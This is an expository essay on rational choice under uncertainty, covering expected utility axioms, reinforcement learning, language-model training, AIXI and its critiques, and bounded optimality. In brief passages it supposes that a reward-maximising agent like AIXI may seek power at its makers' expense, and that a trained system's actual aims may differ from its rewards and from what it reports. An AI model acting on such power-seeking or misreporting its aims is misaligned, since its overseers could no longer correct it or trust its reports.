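# Rational choice under uncertainty in machine and human agents

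## What it means to choose optimally under uncertainty

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its actions will lead to. An agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a robot or a computer program. The standard answer is expected utility theory, in which the agent assigns each possible result a number for how good it is, averages those numbers for each action, weighted by probability, and takes the action with the highest average. Daniel Bernoulli used the idea in 1738 to explain why a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance at 20,000, but a pauper could not. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived it from axioms about preference, and in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended it to cases where the probabilities are not given.

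The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) treats maximising expected utility as a minimal account of rationality. The account concerns how an agent's beliefs, desires and choices fit together, not whether the desires are good. It also underlies much of AI. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview of how machines learn to act from rewards, presents the basic objective of reinforcement learning as an instance of maximising expected utility.

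### One parcel, two roads

A delivery robot with one parcel can take either of two routes. The main road has a 20% chance of being blocked, and takes 20 minutes if it is clear or 60 if it is blocked. The back road always takes 30 minutes.

| Route | No blockage (80%) | Blockage (20%) | Average time | Chance of arriving within 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 20 min | 60 min | 28 min | 80% |
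| Back road | 30 min | 30 min | 30 min | 100% |

Whether there is a blockage is a state of the world, something outside the robot's control. An outcome is what finally happens and matters, here a delivery after so many minutes. A belief is a probability that the agent itself attaches to a state, such as this robot's 20%. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each, so choosing the main road means choosing a lottery with an 80% chance of 20 minutes and a 20% chance of 60. The back road is a lottery too, just a dull one. A utility function $u$ assigns numbers to outcomes so that better outcomes get higher numbers. The expected utility of an action $a$ is then

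$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, u(o),$$

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes $o$, and $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of $o$ if the agent does $a$.

Suppose every minute of delay is equally bad, so that utility is minus the number of minutes. The main road has an expected utility of −28 and the back road −30, so the robot should take the main road. Now suppose the customer leaves after 40 minutes and all that matters is catching them, so that utility is 1 for arriving in time and 0 for arriving late. The main road then has an expected utility of 0.8 and the back road 1, so the robot should take the back road. The roads and the robot's beliefs are the same in both cases, so we can't say which road is optimal without specifying what the robot is trying to achieve.

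The optimal choice also depends on the sizes of the gaps between outcomes, not just their order. A cautious robot might prefer 20 minutes to 30 and 30 to 60, just like the robot that minimises average time, but with utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0. The main road then has an expected utility of 0.8 and the back road 0.9, so the cautious robot should take the back road. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the same point with the choice of whether to take an umbrella on a walk. Two sets of utilities rank the possible results identically, but taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility under one set (5 against 4), and leaving it at home has the higher expected utility under the other (4.4 against 4).

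### What a traffic report is worth

Before setting off, the robot gets a traffic report that is right 90% of the time, on clear and blocked mornings alike. Today's report is "blocked". Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

$$P(\text{blocked} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{blocked})\,P(\text{blocked})}{P(\text{report})} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} \approx 0.69.$$

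After an alarm, the chance of a blockage is 69% rather than 90% because clear mornings are four times as common as blocked ones, which gives false alarms more chances to occur. In a hundred mornings, the robot should expect 18 true alarms and 8 false ones. At 69%, the main road averages almost 48 minutes, so the robot that minimises average time switches to the back road. Its switching point is a 25% chance of a blockage, where both routes average 30 minutes. After a "clear" report, the chance of a blockage drops to about 3%, and the main road averages 21 minutes.

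We can use the same arithmetic to calculate the value of information before it arrives. If the report were always right, the robot would take the main road on the 80% of mornings when it is clear and the back road on the rest, for an average of 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 30 = 22 minutes. Its best average without a report is 28 minutes, so a perfect report saves 6 minutes on average. By the same method, the 90% report saves 4.6 minutes.

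Both reports are worth nothing to the robot with the 40-minute deadline, because the back road already gets it there in time every morning and no news could improve on that. An agent of this kind values information only for the better choices it makes possible. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey meant to draw mathematicians into the field, contrasts this with active inference, a model from neuroscience in which the agent places a value directly on what it expects to learn. Levine describes this direct value as a substitute that takes less computation than the planning exact maximisation would require.

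### Four axioms and what follows from them

One traditional argument for choosing by the average outcome, rather than the worst or most likely one, is based on the long run. Over many similar, independent trials, the average gain per trial is almost certain to be close to the expected value. This is a decent argument for a robot that makes the same trip every morning, but a much weaker one for a person choosing a career, which few people do more than a handful of times.

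Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave a different kind of reason. They started from preferences between lotteries, with no numbers for value anywhere, and asked when such preferences amount to maximising an average. Write $A \succeq B$ when the agent likes lottery $A$ at least as much as lottery $B$, and $A \sim B$ when it is indifferent. Write $pA + (1-p)C$ for the lottery that gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise. The four axioms are:

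1. Completeness: for any $A$ and $B$, either $A \succeq B$ or $B \succeq A$, or both. The agent can compare any two lotteries, even if the verdict is a tie.
2. Transitivity: if $A \succeq B$ and $B \succeq C$, then $A \succeq C$. Preferences do not run in circles.
3. Continuity: if $A \succeq B \succeq C$, there is some probability $p$ for which $pA + (1-p)C \sim B$. Some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle.
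4. Independence: for any $C$ and any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, $A \succeq B$ if and only if $pA + (1-p)C \succeq pB + (1-p)C$. Mixing the same third lottery into both options, in the same proportion, never reverses a preference.

Continuity makes utility measurable. Suppose a robot must choose between a guaranteed 30-minute trip and a gamble between 20 and 60 minutes, and the odds are adjusted until it is indifferent. The robot that minimises average time is indifferent when the chance of 20 minutes is 75%, while the cautious robot is indifferent at 90%. These percentages are the two robots' utilities for a 30-minute trip, on a scale where 60 minutes counts as 0 and 20 minutes as 1.

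The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit. For any positive $a$ and any $b$, $au + b$ represents the same preferences as $u$, so 10 units of utility for one agent cannot be meaningfully compared with 10 units for another. Preferences that satisfy the axioms are called coherent.

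All four axioms have critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether an agent must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty, as completeness requires. Continuity seems wrong to people who believe no chance of death, however small, is worth accepting for ten dollars, though the same people will cross a street, at some small risk, to pick up a ten-dollar bill. People's actual choices also depart from the theory in well-documented ways, which the encyclopedia's entry *Descriptive Decision Theory* covers. Philosophers also dispute whether a highly capable agent would have to satisfy the axioms.

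The theorem establishes only that a coherent agent behaves *as if* it were maximising expected utility. The agent need not store a utility function or compute an average. In this example, a robot running on one line of code, "back road after a 'blocked' report, main road otherwise", makes exactly the choices that minimise average time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on rational choice reports that several philosophers go further, arguing that the same preferences also fit a description on which the agent has incoherent beliefs and fails to maximise expected utility. Anyone who wants to conclude that the agent really has the beliefs and utilities in the expected-utility description needs a further argument.

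An expected utility maximiser averages over utilities, not over minutes or money, though it is also commonly misread as a gambler who cares only about average payoffs. The cautious robot, which gives up two minutes a day to avoid any chance of an hour in traffic, is as coherent as the robot that does not. Bernoulli's pauper can be coherent too. How cautious or bold an agent is depends on the shape of its utility function, and it is risk-neutral, meaning that it chooses by average payoff alone, only if its utility rises in a straight line with the payoff.

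A correct choice can turn out badly through bad luck. If the robot that minimises average time has no report, takes the main road, and sits behind an accident for an hour, it still chose correctly, because the formula uses only the probabilities at the moment of choosing. A second robot with the same goal and beliefs that took the back road that morning made a worse choice, even though it got a better result. A single bad outcome is therefore very weak evidence of a bad decision.

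### When nobody supplies the probabilities

The robot's 20% was stipulated. Von Neumann and Morgenstern likewise assumed that the probabilities in a lottery are given, which economists since Frank Knight have called choice under risk. Most real choices are made under uncertainty in Knight's sense, where the probabilities are not given. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for the summit, for example, may have weather statistics but still has to judge how far they apply to today.

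Savage inferred an agent's beliefs from its choices between bets. Suppose the robot can bet on a blockage or on a fair coin landing heads, for the same prize. If it prefers the coin, it treats a blockage as less than 50% likely, and comparisons with events of other probabilities give a more precise figure. In Savage's theory, agents have preferences over acts, and an act assigns an outcome to every state. His axioms again include completeness and transitivity. The counterpart of independence is the "sure-thing principle", which requires an agent comparing two acts to ignore the states where both lead to the same outcome. Other axioms require that an outcome be equally good in every state, and that the size of the prize not affect which event the agent would rather bet on. Savage proved that an agent satisfying these axioms and two more technical conditions acts as if it maximised expected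 utility, using one particular set of probabilities and a utility function that is unique in the same sense as before.

Savage's method infers both what an agent believes and what it wants from its choices alone, but it requires the agent to have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states. These include acts that nobody could perform, such as one that yields total bliss for everyone even in the state where a meteor wipes out humanity. No human or machine will ever make enough choices to reveal all of these preferences.

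### From single choices to policies

Most agents choose again and again, and what they do now changes what they face later. The usual framework describes the situation at step $t$ by a state $s_t$, in which the agent takes an action $a_t$. ("State" has a wider meaning here than in the parcel example, since the agent's own actions help to determine it.) A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every situation the agent may meet. A reward $R(s_t, a_t)$ is a number attached to taking that action in that state. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected total,

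$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over everything that might happen under the policy, starting from $s_0$. This is expected utility again, with whole histories as the outcomes.

Often the designer also multiplies each reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay. In an example of Murphy's, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent has a reason to hurry. If the agent cannot see the state directly, it can keep a probability for each possible state and update those probabilities by Bayes' rule after every observation. In principle that is enough for optimal choice, but in practice, Murphy writes, the computation is "wildly intractable", and every real system approximates.

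Can a reward at each step express any goal an agent might have? The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that it can, a claim known as the reward hypothesis. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what the claim requires. The four axioms, applied to whole histories, guarantee a utility for each history. To break that utility into rewards that depend only on the current step, they needed a fifth axiom, which is equivalent to

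$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

Here $t$ is a single step, $h$ is the history that follows it, and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount between 0 and 1 that may vary from step to step. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) derived a similar form by assuming that preferences are memoryless. They found that the ordinary sum of rewards requires an even stronger condition.

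The deadline robot shows how a sensible goal can fail the fifth axiom. A 20-minute trip and a 30-minute trip are both in time, so both have utility 1. If the same 15-minute loading stop is added before each, the equation implies that the two longer trips must also have equal utility, since the stop adds the same reward and applies the same discount to both. But one now takes 35 minutes and succeeds, while the other takes 45 and fails. Letting the robot see a clock fixes this, because "one point for handing over the parcel with the clock at 40 or less" is then a reward that depends only on the current step. Some other goals cannot be fixed this way. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that rewards cannot encode a goal with two values that the agent is unable to compare.

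A designer uses a reward to try to express what they want. Training then uses the reward to shape a learned policy, meaning one that isn't written by hand. Levine notes that the trained system often does not pursue the reward as its goal, particularly once its surroundings differ from those in training.

A policy is usually scored by its regret, which is how much less it earns, on average, than the best policy for the agent's actual environment. Suppose the robot makes its delivery every morning, wants to minimise average time, gets no traffic reports, and does not know how often the main road is blocked. If it knew the 20% figure, its best policy would be to take the main road every day. If it instead tries the back road for ten mornings and then settles on the main road, its regret reaches 10 × 2 = 20 minutes and stops growing. An accident on a main-road morning adds no regret, because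 the best policy would have taken the main road that morning too. But if two early accidents lead the robot to abandon the main road for good, its regret grows by two minutes every morning from then on.

An agent learns successfully when its regret stops growing or grows ever more slowly. No method can guarantee this in every environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the standard obstacle, an environment with a trap that the agent cannot leave. If the agent cannot tell in advance which action leads to the trap, every policy does badly in at least one possible environment, and its losses there keep growing for as long as it runs.

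Low regret and high expected utility are different standards. As Murphy explains, an agent that maximises expected utility needs a prior, an initial set of probabilities over the environments it might be in, and does as well as possible on average under that prior. Regret measures how much worse the agent does than a policy that already knows the true environment. An agent with sensible beliefs and flawless reasoning will usually have some regret because it had to learn.

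### Training a language model

The same terms apply to a language model, a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the network is the policy. In pretraining, the first stage, an algorithm adjusts the network on a huge body of text until it assigns high probability to what people wrote. Developers then train it on examples of instructions with good responses. Commonly, they next have raters pick the better of two answers, train a reward model to predict those picks, and use its score as the reward. A reasoning model gets another round of training, in which it writes out a chain of reasoning of any length before it answers. The reward typically depends only on whether the final answer is right, which a program can check in mathematics and coding. The Chinese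 company DeepSeek demonstrated this method in January 2025 with R1-Zero. According to Murphy, most researchers think such training amplifies patterns of reasoning already in the pretraining text rather than creating them. No one writes a utility function or a list of beliefs into the network at any stage, so researchers must infer any it has from its behaviour and from what they can find inside it.

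### Beliefs, aims and the quality of a choice

It is hard to tell from an agent's behaviour whether it chose optimally. Suppose a robot takes the back road on a morning with no traffic report. It may have a deadline and correctly believe that the chance of a blockage is 20%. It may be minimising average time but falsely believe that the chance is 40%. Or it may have the correct belief and aim to save time, but have miscalculated. Levine cites a general result that, without further assumptions, the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs about the world.

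The explanations call for different remedies. In one of Levine's examples, a drone with a perfectly friendly goal sets a pizza down in traffic because its map marks a highway as the address. A better goal would not prevent this. For any agent, human or machine, we therefore need to find out what it believes about the world and the effects of its actions, what it pursues, and whether its choices are the best it could make given those beliefs, that aim and its computing power. What it pursues may differ both from what its designers rewarded and from what it reports when asked. We need to know its beliefs and aim before we can judge its choices. Anyone who grades the deadline robot on its average time, for example, will find it two minutes too slow every day and look for a fault that does not exist.

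## AIXI, an ideal agent with unlimited computing power

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) and developed in a 2005 book. The definition specifies what the agent believes and what it pursues, both of which we have to infer for most agents. AIXI assigns a probability to every world that a computer could simulate. It aims to maximize the total reward it will receive, so it always takes the action with the highest expected total. It has unlimited time and memory to find that action.

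AIXI is the fullest attempt yet to define an optimal agent without knowing in advance what world it will face. In 2000 Hutter argued that it was "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible", but in 2015 he co-wrote a paper that undermined most of the case for that claim.

### The equation, from right to left

AIXI borrows its probabilities from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 proposed a general method for predicting how any sequence of symbols will continue.

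Each hypothesis about the world is a computer program $q$, run on a universal Turing machine $U$, an idealised computer that can run any program. The program takes in the agent's actions one at a time and outputs a percept after each, consisting of an observation and a reward. A program $\ell(q)$ bits long has a prior weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 and an 11-bit program gets 1/2,048. This weighting is the Solomonoff prior, a numerical form of Occam's razor, the rule that simpler explanations deserve more belief. A program's weight is also the probability of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit.

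As AIXI receives percepts, it discards every program that would have produced different ones and leaves the relative weights of the remaining programs unchanged. For deterministic programs, this is all that Bayes' rule requires.

AIXI then plans ahead to the last step of its life, $m$. At step $t$ it chooses

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \big[r_t + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)},$$

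where $e_k$ is the percept at step $k$, $r_k$ is the reward in it, and $a_{1:m}$ and $e_{1:m}$ are all the actions and percepts from first to last. The sum on the far right adds up the weights of the programs that would answer those actions with those percepts. The past percepts are already fixed, so a program that got them wrong adds nothing. The square bracket holds the rewards still to come. To its left, sums and maxima alternate. Each sum averages over what the world might do next, and each maximum picks the agent's best reply to it. The plan therefore takes into account what the agent will have learned by the time it has to act again.

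### Two buttons and three programs

Suppose an agent has two buttons, A and B, and will press twice in its life. Only three programs are in the running.

| Program | Length | Prior weight | Share of total | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "B is dead" | 2 bits | 1/4 | 50% | 4 | 0 |
| "B is the jackpot" | 3 bits | 1/8 | 25% | 4 | 8 |
| "A is dead" | 3 bits | 1/8 | 25% | 0 | 2 |

With one press, the agent should choose A, which pays 3 on average against 2.5 for B. With two presses, it should start with B. B pays a different amount under each program, so pressing it once reveals which program is right. The agent can then press the better button for 4, 8 or 2 points, an average of 4.5, which brings the average total for both presses to 7.

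Pressing A first yields 3 on average. If it yields 4, "B is dead" remains possible with probability two thirds and "B is the jackpot" with probability one third. Pressing A again would then yield 4, compared with an average of 2.7 for B, so the agent presses A. If the first press yields nothing, the agent presses B, which yields 2. Across both cases, the second press yields 3.5 on average, which brings the expected total to 6.5.

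Starting with B loses half a point now but gains a whole point later. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), explains that AIXI explores only for gains of this kind and stops once it is certain enough.

### What AIXI is best at

AIXI earns the highest expected reward of any agent, averaged over all computable environments with Solomonoff's weights. Genewein and colleagues call this the precise sense in which it is optimal. But AIXI does not earn the most in every environment. For example, if B is dead, the agent above finishes with 4 points when it could have had 8. Shane Legg and Hutter later used the same weighted average to define a measure of intelligence, on which AIXI scores highest by definition.

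AIXI is best on average in this sense almost by definition, so the results on learning are more informative. When Solomonoff's method predicts a sequence that some program generates, its total number of mistakes is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest such program. A version of this guarantee holds for AIXI, whose estimate of the reward its own policy will bring converges on the true value. But the guarantee doesn't cover actions AIXI never takes, so AIXI may stay wrong about those forever.

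### Bad priors

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, which here means the choice of universal Turing machine. The choice hardly matters for prediction, because any universal machine can run another's programs using a translator of fixed length. Switching machines therefore changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant.

The choice of machine can matter a great deal for an agent that acts. Suppose a different machine needs 6 bits for "B is the jackpot", which cuts that program's weight to 1/64. Starting with A is now worth about 6.1 and starting with B about 4.5. The agent presses A, gets 4, and presses A again. If B really is the jackpot, the agent has earned 8 instead of 16 and will never find out, because unlike a predictor, which sees the right answer whatever it guessed, it doesn't see what the other button would have given.

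Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how far this can go. Take any computable policy $\pi$, such as "do nothing". Let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture, meaning all the computable environments with their weights. Now define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$, and pays nothing forever from the moment it deviates. Leike and Hutter call that fate hell, and call the following prior dogmatic:

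$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

This prior still gives every computable environment some weight, so it is a legitimate universal prior. While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ produce the same percepts with the same probabilities, so no experience can shift its belief in $\nu$ from $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. Rewards run from 0 to 1, so the expected reward from deviating is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. AIXI will therefore follow $\pi$ as long as it expects a reward above $\varepsilon$ from doing so. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent is 99% sure that disobedience leads to hell, and it will follow any policy $\pi$ from which it expects more than a hundredth of the maximum reward.

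One such agent must predict bits, and the policy it dogmatically follows gets every third bit right. It scores a third, when tossing a coin would score a half. Its choice is the best one given its beliefs, but those beliefs keep it from ever making the test that would correct them. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids the problem in this task, because threats about later rewards don't affect its choices.

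A second construction works for any agent with a finite lifetime of $m$ steps. Leike and Hutter built a machine that uses the first $m$ bits of each program as a key to scramble the agent's actions. All the keys carry equal weight, so every sequence of actions leads to the same probability distribution over percepts, and every policy is optimal.

Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural machine would be. Requiring short translators to and from a reference machine still leaves the reference machine to be chosen. The dogmatic machine is also fairly close to the ordinary one. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it needs only 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The translator in the other direction has to include a description of the dogma, but that description can be short, as it is for "do nothing". In 2010, Markus Müller looked for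 a natural machine by letting universal machines simulate one another and seeking a stable distribution over them, but no such distribution exists.

The measure of intelligence also depends on the prior. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the bottom of a scale based on another machine, and on scales based on some machines, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. Genewein and colleagues suggest that in practice the remedy may be to train on as much data from interesting sources as possible. This should help where the data cover actions the agent would otherwise never try.

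### Standards that do not depend on the prior

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, whatever the prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that never does anything. If a rival does better than a given policy in some environment, the two must act differently after some history. A simple computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever for the given policy's action and 0 forever for the rival's. The rival does worse in that environment, so it does not do at least as well in every environment.

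Asymptotic optimality is a more demanding standard for an agent's long-run performance. It is based on the gap, at each step, between the future reward the agent can expect and the most that any policy could expect from the same position. Strong asymptotic optimality requires this gap to shrink to zero in every environment of the class, while the weak version requires only that the average gap over all steps so far shrink to zero.

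Laurent Orseau showed that AIXI meets neither standard across all computable environments. Because AIXI discounts the future, it has to start collecting rewards early, and it stops exploring while something better may still be undiscovered. No agent that always acts the same way after the same history can be strongly asymptotically optimal. Kim and Lee (2026) recount in *A Model-Free Universal AI* that, with rewards between 0 and 1, such an agent cannot even guarantee that its gap from the optimal value will eventually stay below 1/4.

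Agents that explore more than AIXI do better. BayesExp, a variant of AIXI that Tor Lattimore designed in 2013, has a separate exploration component and is weakly asymptotically optimal on any universal machine. Kim and Lee proved that their agent, AIQI, can eventually keep its gap below any chosen positive level. It takes a random action a small, fixed fraction of the time, forever.

Probably no one would want such an agent. BayesExp has to try actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The standard also measures the gap from the agent's current situation, so it doesn't penalize anything irreversible the agent has already done. A delivery robot that drove into a river to see what would happen could still meet the standard, because every policy earns the same reward once the robot is on the riverbed. Leike and Hutter left open what a good standard would be.

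AIXI does better in environments where the agent can recover from its mistakes. Hutter proved in 2002 that if a single policy can close the gap with optimal performance in every environment of some class, AIXI with a prior over that class closes it too. If the agent plans further and further ahead as it ages, this result covers environments where it can see the state and can always return to any state it has left. The class of all computable environments includes some with traps, from which the agent cannot recover, so no policy closes the gap in all of them.

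### What a computer can do instead

No computer can run AIXI. It would need the output of every program, and some programs run forever without producing the next percept. No general method can distinguish these from programs that are merely slow. A computer can add up the weights of the programs that have already given the right output, and the total can only rise as it runs more programs for longer, but it can't calculate how much weight is still missing.

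Hutter designed a version that a computer could run in principle. In each cycle it considers all programs up to $l$ bits long, gives each at most $t$ steps, uses formal proofs about the programs to identify the best one, and acts on it. Hutter (2000) showed in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* that this agent does better than any other with the same limits. But it needs time of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ per cycle, and at 100 bits that means about $10^{30}$ programs for every decision. Because it uses far more computing than the agents it outperforms, it does not show which program is best for a given finite machine.

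Joel Veness and colleagues published a more practical approximation in 2011, which considers a much smaller class of environments and samples possible futures instead of going through them all. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, reports that this single agent learned small games (tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker) by trial and error, without being given the rules. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large neural network to predict internet text can also count as approximating AIXI, or at least the part that Solomonoff supplied. On this view, planning still has to be added. They describe the argument as neither complete nor conclusive.

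### An agent outside its own world

Another objection to AIXI would remain however much computing power it had. AIXI sends actions into its environment and receives percepts, and nothing in the environment can alter the rule by which it chooses. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, mention a common comparison with a person playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen but is not inside the game. A real robot is part of its environment, so if it drives through deep water and its processor gets wet, the environment has changed how it chooses. None of AIXI's hypotheses can describe that change. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's 2019 work on embedded agency made this a standard objection to models like AIXI.

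Two AIXI agents in the same world also could not form a correct theory of each other, because AIXI considers only computable hypotheses and is not itself computable. Adding more powerful machines to the hypotheses doesn't help, because the agent then needs even more power to reason about them.

The most direct fix is to treat actions and percepts as a single sequence and predict all of it with Solomonoff's prior. Wyeth and Hutter proved that this can fail even in a very simple environment, where each percept copies the agent's last action. In their proof an adversary picks the actions, so an agent that picks its own might never encounter the failure. Rescaling the predictions so that they add up to 1 prevents the failure in environments without chance.

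A deeper repair uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what machines will probably do, including machines that consult the same oracle. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether it is more likely than not to output 1, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. Any definite answer would be wrong. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering yes or no with equal probability, so the machine outputs 1 exactly half the time. An AIXI with such an oracle is no more powerful than the environments it reasons about, and it can belong to its own set of hypotheses. Kusum (2026) proved in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that the corresponding Solomonoff predictor learns partial patterns, such as "every even bit repeats the one before", even when no computable process generates the other bits. The ordinary Solomonoff prior can fail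 to learn partial patterns in such cases.

Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. A computer can approximate a suitable oracle ever more closely, though the remaining error is unknown. The agent still has unlimited computing power, which they regard as a serious limitation of the approach.

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It predicts how it will behave later, works out what each action would be worth given that behavior, and takes the best one, rather than searching through all possible plans. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that people arguably plan this way too, since we plan without knowing which strategy we will end up following. The original proof that Self-AIXI becomes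 optimal relied on assumptions that Kim and Lee, following Cole Wyeth, consider unjustified. They showed that with a little random exploration, it gets close to optimal without those assumptions. Both agents must still give some weight to the truth about themselves and their world, a condition that reflective oracles can meet.

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) removes this separation. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe that includes the agent, so its own actions can be evidence about everything else, including other agents like it.

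This can change which action is best. Suppose two identical agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner 0. In classical game theory, the twin's choice is treated as independent, so defecting scores higher whatever the twin does. An agent of the kind Meulemans and colleagues describe expects its twin to choose as it does, so it expects 3 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and it cooperates. The two approaches interpret $P(o \mid a)$ in the expected-utility formula differently. In causal decision theory, it is the probability that the action would bring about the outcome, while in evidential decision theory, it is the probability of the outcome given the evidence that the agent has taken the action. Meulemans and colleagues argue that the evidential reading is the rational one for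 an embedded agent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms can't be used to decide between the readings, because the probabilities are already given in their framework.

### Goals other than reward

AIXI pursues a reward signal, which arguably gives it a reason to seek power whatever rewards its makers choose, even at their expense. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replaced the sum of rewards with a utility for each whole history of actions and percepts. Some utility functions of this kind have no optimal policy. Suppose the agent can press a button once, at any step $t$, for a utility of $1 - 1/t$. Pressing at step 10 gives 0.9 and at step 100 gives 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that always waits gets nothing. Wyeth and Hutter proved that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous,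 which means that what happens far enough in the future makes almost no difference to the utility.

They also had to decide how to handle programs that stop producing percepts. One convention is to treat the silence as the agent's death. In their example, a safe action always pays 1, while a risky one pays 2 but has a 50% chance each time of ending the interaction before it pays. The reward at step $t$ is weighted by $2^{-t}$. Under this convention, always playing safe is worth 1, compared with 2/3 for always taking the risk.

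Silence could also mean that the program just has no prediction. A cautious agent would then assume the lowest reward this environment gives, which is 1. Under that assumption, always taking the risk is worth 4/3, so it becomes the better policy. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that silence tends to coincide with death, but they don't think ignorance alone justifies assuming the worst.

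## A mail-sorting machine and the best program for limited hardware

AIXI can consider everything because it has unlimited computation. Real agents take time to calculate, and the world changes while they do. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Herbert Simon (1955) saw no evidence that people facing a complex choice calculate expected utilities. He suggested that they search until they find an option that is good enough.

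In one of Simon's examples, a person selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price and takes the first offer of at least that much. Simon called this threshold an aspiration level and soon afterwards named the method satisficing. Satisficing can save a lot of work. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about $10^{24}$ variations. By looking for a good move instead of the best one, he needed to examine fewer than 100 variations in each of two test positions.

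A seller who knew the odds could calculate the best threshold. Suppose one offer arrives on each of three days, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000. On the last day the seller must take the offer, which averages $15,000. On the second day the seller should therefore refuse $12,000, so a seller who reaches that day can expect $16,000 on average. On the first day, then, the seller should accept only $18,000. Simon derived the general rule that today's threshold should equal the price the seller can expect after refusing today's offer and choosing well from then on.

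Taking the first good-enough offer is thus optimal here if the seller sets the thresholds correctly. But that requires knowing the probabilities of all future offers, which Simon thought most sellers don't. They start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in. More generally, Simon proposed that aspirations rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. This plausibly describes what people do, but it doesn't specify which simple procedure a given chooser ought to use.

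### From the best action to the best program

Forty years later, two computer scientists gave that question a precise answer. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, started from the fact that the best action is often one that no program could find in time. A chess program that searches every line to the end will eventually return the right move, but it might take $10^{50}$ times too long, and it would lose on the clock. So they asked for the best program instead:

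$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that the machine $M$ can run, and $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ is the expected utility of running program $l$ on that machine, averaged over the environments $\mathbf{E}$ it might face. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs a program in $\mathcal{L}_M$ that maximizes $V$. The definition needs no separate penalty for slowness, because $V$ depends on what happens in the world while the program runs. The utility function is the designer's, and the program need not contain it.

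Some program always meets this standard. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of chess programs, so at least one of them has the best expected score under tournament rules. Russell and Subramanian say they are not yet ready to identify such a program.

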